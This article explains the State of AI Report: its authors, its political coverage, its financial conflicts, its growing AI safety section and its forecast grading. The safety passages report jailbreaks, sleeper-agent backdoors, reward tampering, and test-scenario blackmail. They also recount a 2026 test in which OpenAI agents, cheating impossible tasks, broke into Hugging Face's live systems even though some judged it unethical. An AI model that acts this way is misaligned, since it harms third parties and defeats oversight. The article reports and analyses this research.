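# The State of AI Report by Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, and its coverage of AI safety

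## What is the State of AI Report, and what does it cover?

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck on artificial intelligence (AI). Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, two technology investors in London, published the first edition on 29 June 2018 and wrote the report together until 2022. Since then, Benaich has produced it with his venture capital firm, Air Street Capital, which invests in AI companies. The ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026. Each edition covers the past year's AI research, business and politics and ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, which are graded in the following edition.

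The State of AI Report is a personal selection. In *State of AI* (2018), Benaich and Hogarth offered "a compilation of the most interesting things we've seen" and thanked Mary Meeker, the American analyst whose yearly *Internet Trends* slides had made the format familiar to investors. They gave no rule for what to include, so an edition is good evidence of what two well-connected investors thought important that year, but much weaker evidence that nothing happened in the areas they left out.

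The early decks open with a glossary, which defines machine learning as the branch of AI that uses statistical techniques to let a machine learn from data without explicit instructions. A model is the result of that training. Later editions use more terms. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable models. AI safety is work to understand and reduce the risks of AI, and alignment is the part of that work that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

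### The authors and how they make an edition

Benaich came to AI from biology, with a Cambridge PhD in computational and experimental cancer biology. He began investing in AI companies in 2013 and was setting up Air Street when the first edition appeared. Kahn (2024), the AI editor of *Fortune*, described him as its "founder and solo general partner", meaning he runs the fund without other partners.

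Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, where his master's project was a computer vision system that classified images of breast cancer biopsies. He then co-founded and ran Songkick, a concert service with 17 million users a month. By 2018 he had put his own money into more than 30 start-ups as an angel investor, and by 2020 into more than 60. By 2022 he had also co-founded Plural, an investment platform for European start-ups.

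Benaich said in an interview with Zeta Alpha, an AI search company, that the report grew out of a series of meetings with Hogarth. The decks credit the two jointly without specifying who did which parts. The Politics section may reflect Hogarth's work, since its recurring heading "AI nationalism" is also the title of an essay he published in June 2018. Hogarth left after the 2022 edition and then built up AI safety work inside the British government. Benaich writes on the project's reference page, *State of AI Report*, that since 2023 he has been the sole author and Air Street's team has produced the deck.

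More people work on the report than "sole author" suggests. For the 2022 edition, Slator's *State of AI Report Highlights* credited two doctoral students, Othmane Sebbouh and Nitarshan Rajkumar, as authors alongside Benaich and Hogarth. For the 2026 edition, Air Street advertised for a remote research assistant to work about 30 days between July and September for a fixed fee of up to $3,000. The duties included summarising technical and policy developments, building charts and slides, checking facts and coordinating peer review. In *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026), Benaich says that much of the effort goes into deciding what deserves attention and debating the evidence with researchers and builders.

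The report's peer reviewers are people Benaich and Hogarth know and ask for comments, and no outside editor can reject the report. In *State of AI Report* (2020), Hogarth and Benaich thanked nine reviewers by name, including Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, and Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla. Such reviewers can catch technical errors that an outsider would miss, though some of them worked for companies the report discusses. The 2020 edition also included invited contributions from companies and research groups.

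The deck goes online as Google Slides and a PDF under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt or sell the material if they credit the source. Its length has varied a lot between editions. The page counts up to 2025 in the table come from Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, an index of all the editions, and the 2026 figure comes from PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

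| Edition | Published | Pages | Sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29 June | 156 | Research, Talent, Industry, Politics, Predictions |
| 2019 | 28 June | 136 | China added |
| 2020 | 1 October | 177 | China dropped |
| 2021 | 12 October | 188 | No change |
| 2022 | 11 October | 114 | Safety added, Talent dropped |
| 2023 | 12 October | 163 | No change |
| 2024 | 10 October | 213 | No change |
| 2025 | 9 October | 313 | Practitioner survey added |
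| 2026 | 8 October | 244 | Research, Industry, Politics, Safety, Predictions |

The Talent section covered where AI researchers train and who hires them. The 2025 practitioner survey drew more than 1,200 respondents, 95% of whom used AI at work or at home. People who work with AI are among the most likely to use it, so the figure is weak evidence of how widely other people do.

### Politics from 2018 to 2026

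The report has had a Politics section from the start, but its subject has changed. In 2018 it was largely about jobs. Benaich and Hogarth reproduced a Pew Research Center survey in which 18% of Americans said they personally knew someone who had lost a job, pay or hours to automation. They followed it with slides on stagnating routine work and on trials of basic income, such as Finland's, which paid 2,000 randomly chosen people €560 a month. They wrote that it was hard to say whether automation was already to blame for the state of the American labour market, because globalisation, weaker unions and demographic change had similar effects.

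The rest of that first section covered governments. China wanted an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030, and France, South Korea, Britain and the European Commission had all announced plans within a few months of one another. The United States had used its committee on foreign investment to block two semiconductor takeovers in a year. Benaich and Hogarth explained the blocked deals by noting that China was importing $260 billion of chips annually and had been buying foreign chip companies to reduce that dependence.

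In *State of AI Report 2019* (2019), Benaich and Hogarth gave China its own section. They reported that Chinese research was gaining influence while the country still ran a trade deficit in semiconductors. They also reported that owners had stopped paying to maintain 91% of five-year-old Chinese design patents and 61% of utility model patents of the same age, which makes a raw count of Chinese filings a poor measure of commercial value. The separate Politics section covered surveillance and public education, including a Finnish plan to teach the basics of AI to 1% of the population.

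The 2020 State of AI Report described two arrests by Detroit police involving facial recognition software. Police arrested Michael Oliver after the software matched him to a man in a phone video, although Oliver has tattoos on his arms and the man in the video did not. They arrested Robert Williams based on a blurry security-camera image and, according to the complaint, held him overnight without explanation. Hogarth and Benaich thought these two known cases were "likely just the tip of the iceberg". The arrests show that police were acting on the software's output without the most basic check, though not how often it fails. Another slide gave a sense of the possible scale, reporting that Clearview had scraped billions of photographs from the web and licensed its face search to more than 600 law enforcement agencies.

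The other half of the 2020 section was about chips. American firms designed over half of the world's advanced chips, but only 12% of production took place in the United States. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract manufacturer, made 60% of its sales to American customers. The American government had begun to require licences from foreign manufacturers that used American equipment to make certain chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Most of the later argument about AI and China concerns dependencies that the slides already covered.

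In *State of AI Report 2021*, Benaich and Hogarth (2021) described the European Union's proposed AI Act, which sorted systems by risk and application, so the rules for a system would depend heavily on its purpose. They also discussed ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines the most advanced chip factories rely on. In *State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) covered the American law that offered subsidies for domestic chip factories, with strategic conditions attached. They compared the subsidies with construction times, since money can change a company's plans much faster than the company can build a working factory. That autumn, the US government also restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

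By October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, governments were taking different approaches to regulating AI. In *State of AI Report 2023* (2023), Benaich contrasted countries that relied on existing law with those drafting rules specifically for AI, and treated control over advanced chips as the only policy instrument already in use. International efforts had produced summits and talks about codes of conduct, but nothing legally binding.

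*State of AI Report 2024* (2024) recorded governments' move to implementing AI policy. The EU had passed its AI Act, the White House had used executive authority to place requirements on frontier models, and several governments had founded institutes to test such models. Benaich noted that these institutes could hire researchers and build tools but had no guarantee that a company would let them examine a given model. He also concluded that American sanctions, the policy that earlier editions had followed most closely, had so far had limited effect on Chinese labs.

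Earlier editions' coverage of AI exports had dealt mostly with US restrictions. In *State of AI Report 2025* (2025), Benaich turned to the export of American AI technology as a strategy for tying other countries to American suppliers.

Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* (2026) describes an example of the risk in such a tie. In June, a US export directive barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by Anthropic. The company suspended both models for all users to comply and announced on 1 July that it had restored access. Benaich concludes that Washington "could withdraw access to critical technology with immediate effect". He is plainly right that it could, since it had just done so, but one short suspension cannot show how long the United States would keep allies cut off, or over what.

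Two further findings in that section concern who controls AI. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon sought access for any lawful use. The national programmes for "sovereign" AI that Benaich selected had pledged about $138 billion in total, some of it still in procurement. He cites an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which shows many countries relying on the same foreign vendor, NVIDIA, for the hardware of their domestic capacity. A government may own the data centre and still depend on foreign companies for the chips and models inside it. Benaich's account of the 2026 edition does not mention employment, the main worry of 2018.

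### Financial interests and the claim to independence

Both authors held shares in companies they wrote about, and they disclosed this from the first edition in 2018. That deck closes with a slide listing ten start-ups and eight public companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and NVIDIA, in which the authors were investors or advisers, personally or through funds. The slide does not separate Benaich's interests from Hogarth's or give the size of any stake. Another slide in the deck reports that NVIDIA's enterprise value had grown tenfold in three years.

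The 2020 disclosure was better because it listed each man's holdings separately, and readers can check them against the slides. Benaich and Air Street held shares in PolyAI, a London company that made conversational software. According to one slide, PolyAI's language model beat Google's BERT in conversational applications. They also held shares in Graphcore, a British chip designer that the executive summary listed with Google and NVIDIA as making "major advances" in AI hardware. Hogarth's holdings included Chorus.ai and ComplyAdvantage, which were both cited as evidence that a forecast about fundraising by language start-ups had come true. The forecast would have been graded correct without them, because the threshold was $100 million and Gong.io alone had raised $200 million.

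In *State of AI Report* (2022), Hogarth and Benaich disclosed a financial interest closer to the subject of AI safety. They listed Hogarth as an angel investor in Anthropic, a frontier lab with a declared focus on safety, and in Helsing, a German company that builds AI for the military. The report also gave safety its own section for the first time that year. A year earlier, they had forecast that Anthropic would establish itself as a "third pole" of research into general AI. For Benaich's interests, they referred readers to Air Street's portfolio. This was less informative than the 2020 disclosure, because a firm's portfolio changes and someone opening the deck years later cannot easily tell what Benaich owned when he wrote it. Two of the nine reviewers thanked in 2020 later co-founded the companies Hogarth invested in, Jack Clark at Anthropic and Torsten Reil at Helsing.

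Later disclosures vary in form. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Benaich acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them. His 2026 launch essay names several of his holdings where it discusses them, with Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey in the part on robotics and the protein-design company Profluent in the part on science. This is more useful to readers than a slide at the back, and it makes the overlap between his investments and the essay's coverage easy to see. Two of the three robotics systems that the essay describes in some detail come from Wayve and Odyssey, and the Odyssey result rests on the company's own experiments.

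The report nevertheless claims to be independent. The State of AI Report's *About the State of AI* distinguishes it from "vendor-sponsored reports", and Benaich's reference page says it is "not sponsored by any AI vendor or lab". If this is accurate, and nothing in the decks contradicts it, no AI company pays for the slides, so none can threaten to withdraw funding. That is useful in a field where suppliers publish much of the market research. But an author can benefit financially without sponsorship. Air Street invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in AI companies, which gain when a widely read survey treats them as important. Air Street also gains if the report makes it better known to founders and investors.

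The disclosures show readers where to look for bias, but they don't prove that any slide is slanted. PolyAI's model may simply have been the best example available. Testing whether the authors' holdings get more favorable treatment would require comparing how often they appear with how often rivals of similar standing do, using a dated list of who owned what. The 2020 deck includes such a list for both authors.

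The overlap also extends to the Politics section. Benaich argues in the 2026 edition that Europe needs sustained spending on researchers, computing power, energy and successive generations of models. He may be right, and the June suspension is a fair argument for his view. But he also owns part of the British company Wayve and the German companies Black Forest Labs and Sereact, and European AI companies like these would be among the most likely to benefit from the spending.

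## How has the report's coverage of AI safety changed?

The first four editions of the State of AI Report had no section on safety. Benaich and Hogarth added one in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, and focused it on the possibility that future AI systems would escape human control. After Hogarth left, Benaich lengthened the section and broadened it to include more ordinary harms, such as fraud with faked video. By 2026, the section's main story was an attack that AI agents had carried out.

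Between 2022 and 2024 the section grew faster than the deck around it. The counts here include the slide that carries the section's title.

| Edition | Safety slides | Whole deck | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13 | 114 | 11.4% |
| 2023 | 18 | 163 | 11.0% |
| 2024 | 30 | 213 | 14.1% |

The share did not rise in 2023, when the argument about human extinction reached the general public. Part of the rise in 2024 came from a change in how Benaich sorted topics. He put Britain's planned safety summit under Politics in 2023, but a year later he put the summit, the new government institutes and the American election campaign under Safety. Without the slides that are mainly about governments (one in 2022, one in 2023 and four in 2024), the share still grew, but by less, from 10.5% in 2022 and 10.4% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2024.

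### Before 2022

The early editions covered some topics under other headings that a later edition might have called safety. The 2020 Politics section, for example, included wrongful arrests, which are harms from AI by any broad definition. In 2019, Benaich and Hogarth also predicted that AI governance would become a bigger topic as systems grew more powerful.

In the 2021 edition, Benaich and Hogarth asked whether enough people were working on alignment. They separated the long-term alignment of very capable future systems from the nearer-term safety of existing products, then counted the researchers devoted to the long-term problem at selected organisations and found fewer than 100. According to the edition's summary page, such a count cannot describe the whole safety field, which matters for how they used the number a year later.

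### The 2022 section

Hogarth and Benaich opened the new section with quotations from three pioneers of computing. Alan Turing said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Marvin Minsky warned in 1984 that a small slip in design could lead powerful machines to put their goals ahead of ours. The worry therefore predates the technology, but the quotations are not evidence that it is correct, and Hogarth and Benaich conceded that many of the concerns "still appear speculative".

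The next slide credited Britain with a lead in acknowledging the risk. In its national AI strategy, published in late 2021, the government said it took seriously the long-term danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was not aligned with human goals. The report's glossary defines AGI as future machines that match and then exceed human ability across all economically valuable tasks. In the passages on the slide, the government acknowledged the risk but promised little beyond horizon scanning and work with security agencies and researchers.

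Hogarth and Benaich cited two surveys of AI researchers. In one, 69% of machine learning researchers thought safety deserved more priority than it was getting. In the other, a survey of researchers who work on language, over 70% expected AI to bring social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century, and nearly 40% thought it could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. According to a note under the chart, its percentages leave out respondents who took no side, so agreement among everyone who answered was probably lower. The surveys are still decent evidence that concern had spread well beyond a fringe.

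Most of the remaining slides were technical. The first method they covered, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has since become standard. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, but this does not by itself make it helpful or polite, so developers use RLHF to adjust it afterwards. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Over many rounds of trial and error, the language model then becomes more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

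OpenAI had used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. This took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training, plus 20,000 hours of human feedback, and users on average preferred the result. The method's weakness is that it trains the model to maximize predicted human approval, so it rewards confident errors if people approve of them.

Another slide described an experiment with a video game called CoinRun. Researchers trained agents on levels with a coin at the far end. Reaching the coin earned a reward and ended the level. In training, an agent that had learned to get the coin would have behaved and scored the same as one that had learned to run to the end. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

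This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Hogarth and Benaich called the CoinRun paper the first empirical demonstration of the problem. The paper shows that good test results are poor evidence of an agent's goal when the tests resemble the training, though an experiment in a simple game can't establish how often the problem occurs in large language models.

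The section also covered early work on looking inside models and on automated red teaming, in which one language model attacks another to provoke unsafe behaviour. New York University researchers had brought GPT-3 to human level on a summarisation task with only 100 pieces of written feedback, which hinted that rankings alone leave out much of the information a human critic could give. The last slide profiled Conjecture, a London start-up that assumed AGI would arrive within five years and would be catastrophic on the current path.

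### The headcount and the funding chart

Hogarth and Benaich used two slides to argue that the field was far too small, but the numbers on both need to be read carefully. They estimated that 300 researchers were working full-time on AI safety, and a chart showed a thirtyfold gap between the field and the wider research community. In their launch post, they placed the 300 "at large AI labs" and compared that number with fewer than 100 the year before.

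The two counts cover different groups, so the apparent tripling in twelve months may overstate the growth. The 2021 count included only people working on long-term alignment at selected organisations, while a slide in the 2022 deck gives a total for everyone working full-time on safety. Some of the increase must be real, because the slide also reports new scholarships and more than 750 people taking an online course in AGI safety, but the published numbers are not enough to work out how much. Benaich's reference page still repeats the launch post's wording, which places the 300 at large AI labs, although the slide also lists new non-profit research groups.

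The funding slide compared money for safety with money for making AI more capable. Philanthropists had increased their giving to safety, above all Dustin Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy and Sam Bankman-Fried through the FTX Foundation. Total safety funding, including venture capital, was still less than DeepMind alone had spent on its operations in 2018.

According to a footnote under the chart, Hogarth and Benaich counted money raised by Adept, Hugging Face, Cohere, AI21, Stability and Inflection as spending on capabilities, and everything raised by Anthropic as spending on safety. Anthropic did publish safety research, which several of the technical slides draw on, but its investors were also paying for it to build large language models. Counting even part of its money as capabilities spending would make the safety total even smaller, so the classification weakens the chart but doesn't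 overturn its conclusion. The classification also made Anthropic, in which Hogarth held shares, look better, and Benaich later relied on it to grade a forecast about alignment funding as fulfilled.

### A wider definition in 2023

The 2022 glossary defined AI safety as a field that tries to mitigate "the catastrophic risks which future AI could pose to humanity". In 2023, Benaich broadened the glossary definition to risks ranging from "minor to catastrophic", but the introduction a page earlier still said the Safety section was about catastrophic risks from highly capable future systems. Both descriptions appeared again in 2024. The section itself covered the wider range of risks.

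Any of several changes could explain the broader definition of safety. Hogarth and Nitarshan Rajkumar, the doctoral student who had helped with the safety material in particular, were no longer on the team in 2023. Alex Chalmers, who had advised technology companies including AI labs at a consultancy, had joined it. The subject had also changed, because millions of people were by then using chatbots that made mistakes and could be prompted to break their rules.

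Benaich introduced the extinction debate by warning readers to treat the whole section skeptically, since researchers had reached no consensus on the actual risks over a reasonable time horizon. He put the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 on one side of the debate. The letter asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he reported that it had 30,000 signatories. The leaders of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a milder 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but didn't ask for a pause.

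The sceptics on the following slide disagreed with the letter for different reasons. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, said that no existing model or technique posed a risk of human extinction, even if one extrapolated its abilities far into the future. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. Joelle Pineau of Meta said that once someone treats one outcome as infinitely bad, rational discussion of any other is impossible. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, argued that talk of extinction distracted from harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers.

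Yann LeCun, also at Meta, thought it premature to discuss making AI safe before anyone had a design for "even dog-level AI". His objection has held up least well, because it depended on AI systems being immature. Three years later, Benaich reported that AI had solved open problems in mathematics and broken into another company's servers. Better models do not resolve Pineau's and Gebru's objections, which do not depend on what AI can do.

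Benaich did not say which side he found more convincing, but he noted that publications on AI ethics still far outnumbered those on extreme risks, even though attention had shifted to safety. Some of that attention came from governments. Britain set up a new taskforce, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned at a US Senate hearing that AI could help people make biological weapons.

The technical slides were less positive about RLHF than those of 2022. Benaich summarised a survey that divided RLHF's problems into those researchers could fix within the method and those that required a different approach. The second group included people being unable to judge answers to tasks too hard for them, and models learning to exploit errors in the reward model. Researchers had also shown how easily users could "jailbreak" a model, or get it to break its own safety rules. Attacks built on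 two general weaknesses of safety training succeeded in more than 96% of the cases tested.

Two of the remedies on these slides reappeared in later editions. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written set of principles, and is then trained on the revisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided for pauses in development if safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities.

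### From warnings to sales in 2024

In the 2024 report, Benaich and Chalmers reported a "vibe shift" from safety to acceleration, which they captioned "2023: AI is dangerous 2024: Plz use my app". Companies that had warned of human extinction now needed to sell subscriptions.

The 2024 edition's main example was OpenAI. The board of its non-profit parent removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and he returned after employees revolted and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, intervened. Jan Leike, who had worked on aligning very capable systems, then left for Anthropic, and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever started his own company. Benaich and Chalmers concluded that one side had "clearly emerged on top", but admitted that the full reasons for Altman's removal were unknown. Benaich's later summary on the website is more sober than the report itself, describing a changing public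 debate.

They described a shift in how companies talked, but the rest of the section suggests that research did not shift in the same way. It has slides on new defences against jailbreaking and on Anthropic's work on breaking down a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. In one experiment, Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved safely at first and maliciously later, and found that the usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. In another, it gave models increasingly tempting chances to cheat. The most serious cheating, in which a model altered its own reward, occurred in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. Benaich and Chalmers rightly noted that this was rare even though the researchers had done their best to encourage it.

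They were similarly careful about biological weapons. OpenAI measured how much GPT-4 helped people plan a biological threat, compared with the internet alone, and found a gain of 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students on a ten-point scale. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found no meaningful change in the risk of an attack. These results applied to the models of the time and don't show that later models are safe.

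The section ended with the question of whether the field was worried about the wrong harms. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found that most misuse of generative AI needed little technical skill, and the section's examples also needed little. Fraudsters used faked video of a finance chief to take $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, and students in South Korea became targets of faked pornography. These cases can be understood without a theory of superintelligence. They fit the 2023 definition but would have looked out of place in the 2022 section.

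### Security in 2025 and a real attack in 2026

The 2025 edition devoted more space to crime and security. According to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, it cited an estimate that AI's offensive cyber abilities were doubling every five months, or increasing roughly fivefold a year. Criminals had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to create false identities and get remote jobs at Fortune 500 companies. Researchers had shown that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards with very little computing power.

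Benaich also returned to the argument of the 2022 funding chart by comparing the budgets of outside safety groups with what leading labs spend in a day. The comparison shows how small independent oversight is, but it is a poor guide to worldwide spending on safety because it leaves out the labs' own safety teams, and the labs' daily spending covers everything they do.

In the 2026 edition, Benaich gave most prominence to an incident at OpenAI. The company had reduced some safeguards to test how well its agents could hack. During the test, agents reached the internet and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained access to credentials and internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

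The research groups METR and Redwood Research traced the attack to tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. About 700 agents took part, trying to cheat the program that scored them. Some recognised that cheating was unethical and outside their remit, but did it anyway. The newsletter Against Moloch quotes an agent's reasoning in one of the year's hacking incidents: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

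The CoinRun agents gave no sign of recognizing that they had the wrong goal. Some of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, described their situation correctly in their reasoning and continued anyway, so teaching a model what its developers want would not have been enough. Benaich draws the narrower lesson that a badly specified objective can do harm far beyond the original task once agents can reach real systems. The incident shows that agents can behave this way, but a single case with weakened safeguards cannot show how often they would do so in ordinary use.

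Benaich also concluded from the clean-up that the labs should give defenders reliable access to their best tools. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the break-in, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence contained attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Filters that block investigators along with attackers put the investigators at a disadvantage, at least when the attackers' agents are running with fewer safeguards. But the labs also have reason to be careful about who gets access. The same edition describes a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude to write guidance software for weapons and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

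Benaich also reports tests suggesting that overseers need to see what an agent does as well as the reasoning it writes down. He reports a more encouraging result from Anthropic, which trained models on documents explaining its constitution, the text that sets out the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories illustrating those values. Blackmail in fictional test scenarios fell from 65% to 19%, a large drop for a method that mostly consists of giving reasons. The method goes further than the Constitutional AI described in the 2023 edition, in which the model used the principles to correct its answers. The models still resorted to blackmail in almost one case in five, and Benaich says nobody has yet established whether the improvement holds outside the tests.

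The section ends with a dispute over slowing AI development. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its most advanced reinforcement learning work after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic described pauses and rollbacks in selected research. Amodei and employees of several frontier labs then called for slower gains in capability, with international coordination to ensure that everyone complied. In 2023, calls for a pause had come mostly from outside the leading labs, and in 2024 Benaich and Chalmers thought opponents of a pause had won the argument.

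The labs' leaders disagree about how much outsiders should evaluate their work and how much each lab should decide for itself. Benaich writes that it is still unsettled who can require a pause, what permits a restart and how anyone verifies compliance. Recent proposals separate research on new capabilities from serving existing customers. A lab would find a pause on research alone much easier to accept, because it could keep selling its existing models. Such a pause would also be harder to check from outside, since the same chips can do both jobs.

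## How good are the report's predictions, and how fairly does it grade them?

Each edition of the State of AI Report makes between six and ten forecasts. A year later, the authors grade each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a short reason. An audit page on the report's website sets out the rules. A forecast should name an event, a threshold and a deadline. A partial is a forecast that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company brought it about. The authors promise never to reword a forecast after publication or quietly revise a verdict. They admit that they grade themselves, and advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

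Few people who publish yearly predictions about AI grade them all in public. The State of AI Report's scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027*, lists all 78 of the report's forecasts since 2018, with a verdict and a reason for each one graded so far. Readers can check the grades, and several are too generous.

### The record through the 2026 edition

The authors have graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The strict hit rate, which counts only the hits, is 48% (33 ÷ 69). The half-credit rate, which counts each partial as half a hit, is 57% ((33 + 6.5) ÷ 69).

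| Forecasts of | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict | Half-credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
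| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The 2025 forecasts did much worse than the others on the strict measure and pulled the overall strict rate down from 53%. This is partly because of timing. One forecast was that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections in 2026, but Benaich had to grade it in early October, before the November vote. He graded it as partial because critics of data centres had won primaries.

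Benaich may also have graded more strictly than in earlier years. He had predicted that a film made with significant use of AI would win major audience praise and spark a backlash. An AI short called *Thanksgiving Day* won a public vote, and the cinema chain AMC then declined to screen it after a backlash. He graded the prediction only a partial hit because he could not establish that the film had won broad acclaim. Several forecasts from earlier years were graded as hits on weaker evidence.

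In July 2026, before the latest ten verdicts, the authors also broke the results down by topic. With half credit, they scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but 44% on hardware and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. They concluded that they were better at predicting what engineers would build than what dealmakers and governments would do within a year. This is plausible, but the investment and geopolitics scores are based on four forecasts each, so one different outcome would move either score by 25 points.

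Many of the failed predictions were too early. In 2018, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Other predictions got the direction wrong. In 2024, Benaich expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off because the companies would struggle to find a product that customers wanted. Investment instead roughly doubled to $3 billion. The State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* says more about this failure than most forecasters publish about theirs. It usefully explains that the prediction had treated whether the robots would sell and whether investors would keep funding the attempt as the same question.

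### Why the hit rate does not measure skill

A hit rate means little unless you know how likely the predicted events were. Suppose one forecaster predicts ten events that each had a 10% chance, and another predicts ten that each had a 90% chance. If five of each forecaster's predictions come true, both have a hit rate of 50%, but the first has done remarkably well and the second badly.

Forecasters can deal with this by stating a probability for every event. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The State of AI Report gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Base rates, meaning how often similar events usually happen, would be a rougher substitute,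 but the report doesn't publish those either.

They reply that most of the forecasts concern unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing or a particular sum being spent within twelve months, so "the honest benchmark is not a coin flip". Someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without telling readers anything useful.

Some of their correct predictions do fit this description. In October 2024, Benaich predicted that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1, then a leading model for step-by-step reasoning, on a range of tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that did so within about three months. The authors also highlight their 2020 forecast that attention-based networks, the design behind modern language models, would take over image recognition.

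But at least four of the 69 forecasts were that things would stay much as they were: deep learning would keep dominating the discussion (2018), self-driving cars would remain largely in development (2019), global governance of AI would make limited progress (2023) and NVIDIA's challengers would fail to weaken its position (2024). The report graded the first a partial and the other three hits. The self-driving forecast was especially safe. It predicted that no company would drive more than 15 million miles in a year, and the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. Leaving out these four lowers the strict rate only to 46% and the half-credit rate to 55%, so safe forecasts do not account for most of the record.

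Better evidence of how difficult the predictions were comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), 31 forecasters estimated how many of that year's eight predictions Benaich and Hogarth would judge true. The median estimate was about 4, with the middle half between 3 and 5, and they later judged 5 true. A median of about half suggests that the forecasters didn't think most of the predictions were unlikely.

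The Metaculus figure has limits as a base rate. Forecasters were predicting Benaich and Hogarth's verdicts, so they may have allowed for generous grading. They also entered their estimates in November and December 2020, after the edition came out on 1 October. During those months, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which later counted as one of the hits. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2021 predictions will be judged true* (2021) repeated the exercise with 30 forecasters. Benaich and Hogarth graded four of the eight 2021 predictions as hits.

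Reviewers can also misjudge how hard a forecast is. DeepLearning.AI's reviewers wrote in *The Year AI Went Industrial* that the 2025 forecasts "mostly seem like matters of course". One of their examples was the forecast that agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, which Benaich later graded a miss. Only two of the ten forecasts were hits, which gives the authors' reply some support.

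### Forecasts about safety and its governance

Six of the graded forecasts concern AI safety or governance. In 2018, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that a major research institution would "go dark", or stop publishing key work openly, because of geopolitical concerns. They graded this a hit because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on alignment, had made its research "non-disclosed by default" and OpenAI had held back its language model GPT-2. The prediction about secrecy was good and early, but OpenAI's stated worry was malicious use, such as fake news, and the scorecard's explanation does not mention geopolitics. Under the report's own rules, a forecast that fails one condition is a partial.

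In 2019, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that AI governance would become a bigger topic and that at least one major AI company would substantially change how it was governed. A year later, they graded the prediction a miss, with the comment "Nope, business as usual".

In 2022, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that an elected politician in Britain, the United States or the European Union would back regulating companies that build artificial general intelligence in the same way as biosafety laboratories, which handle dangerous organisms under strict containment rules. A year later, Benaich found that calls for regulation had grown but nobody had backed this approach, and he graded the prediction a miss. Support from one politician out of thousands would have made it correct, so it clearly failed, provided the search was thorough.

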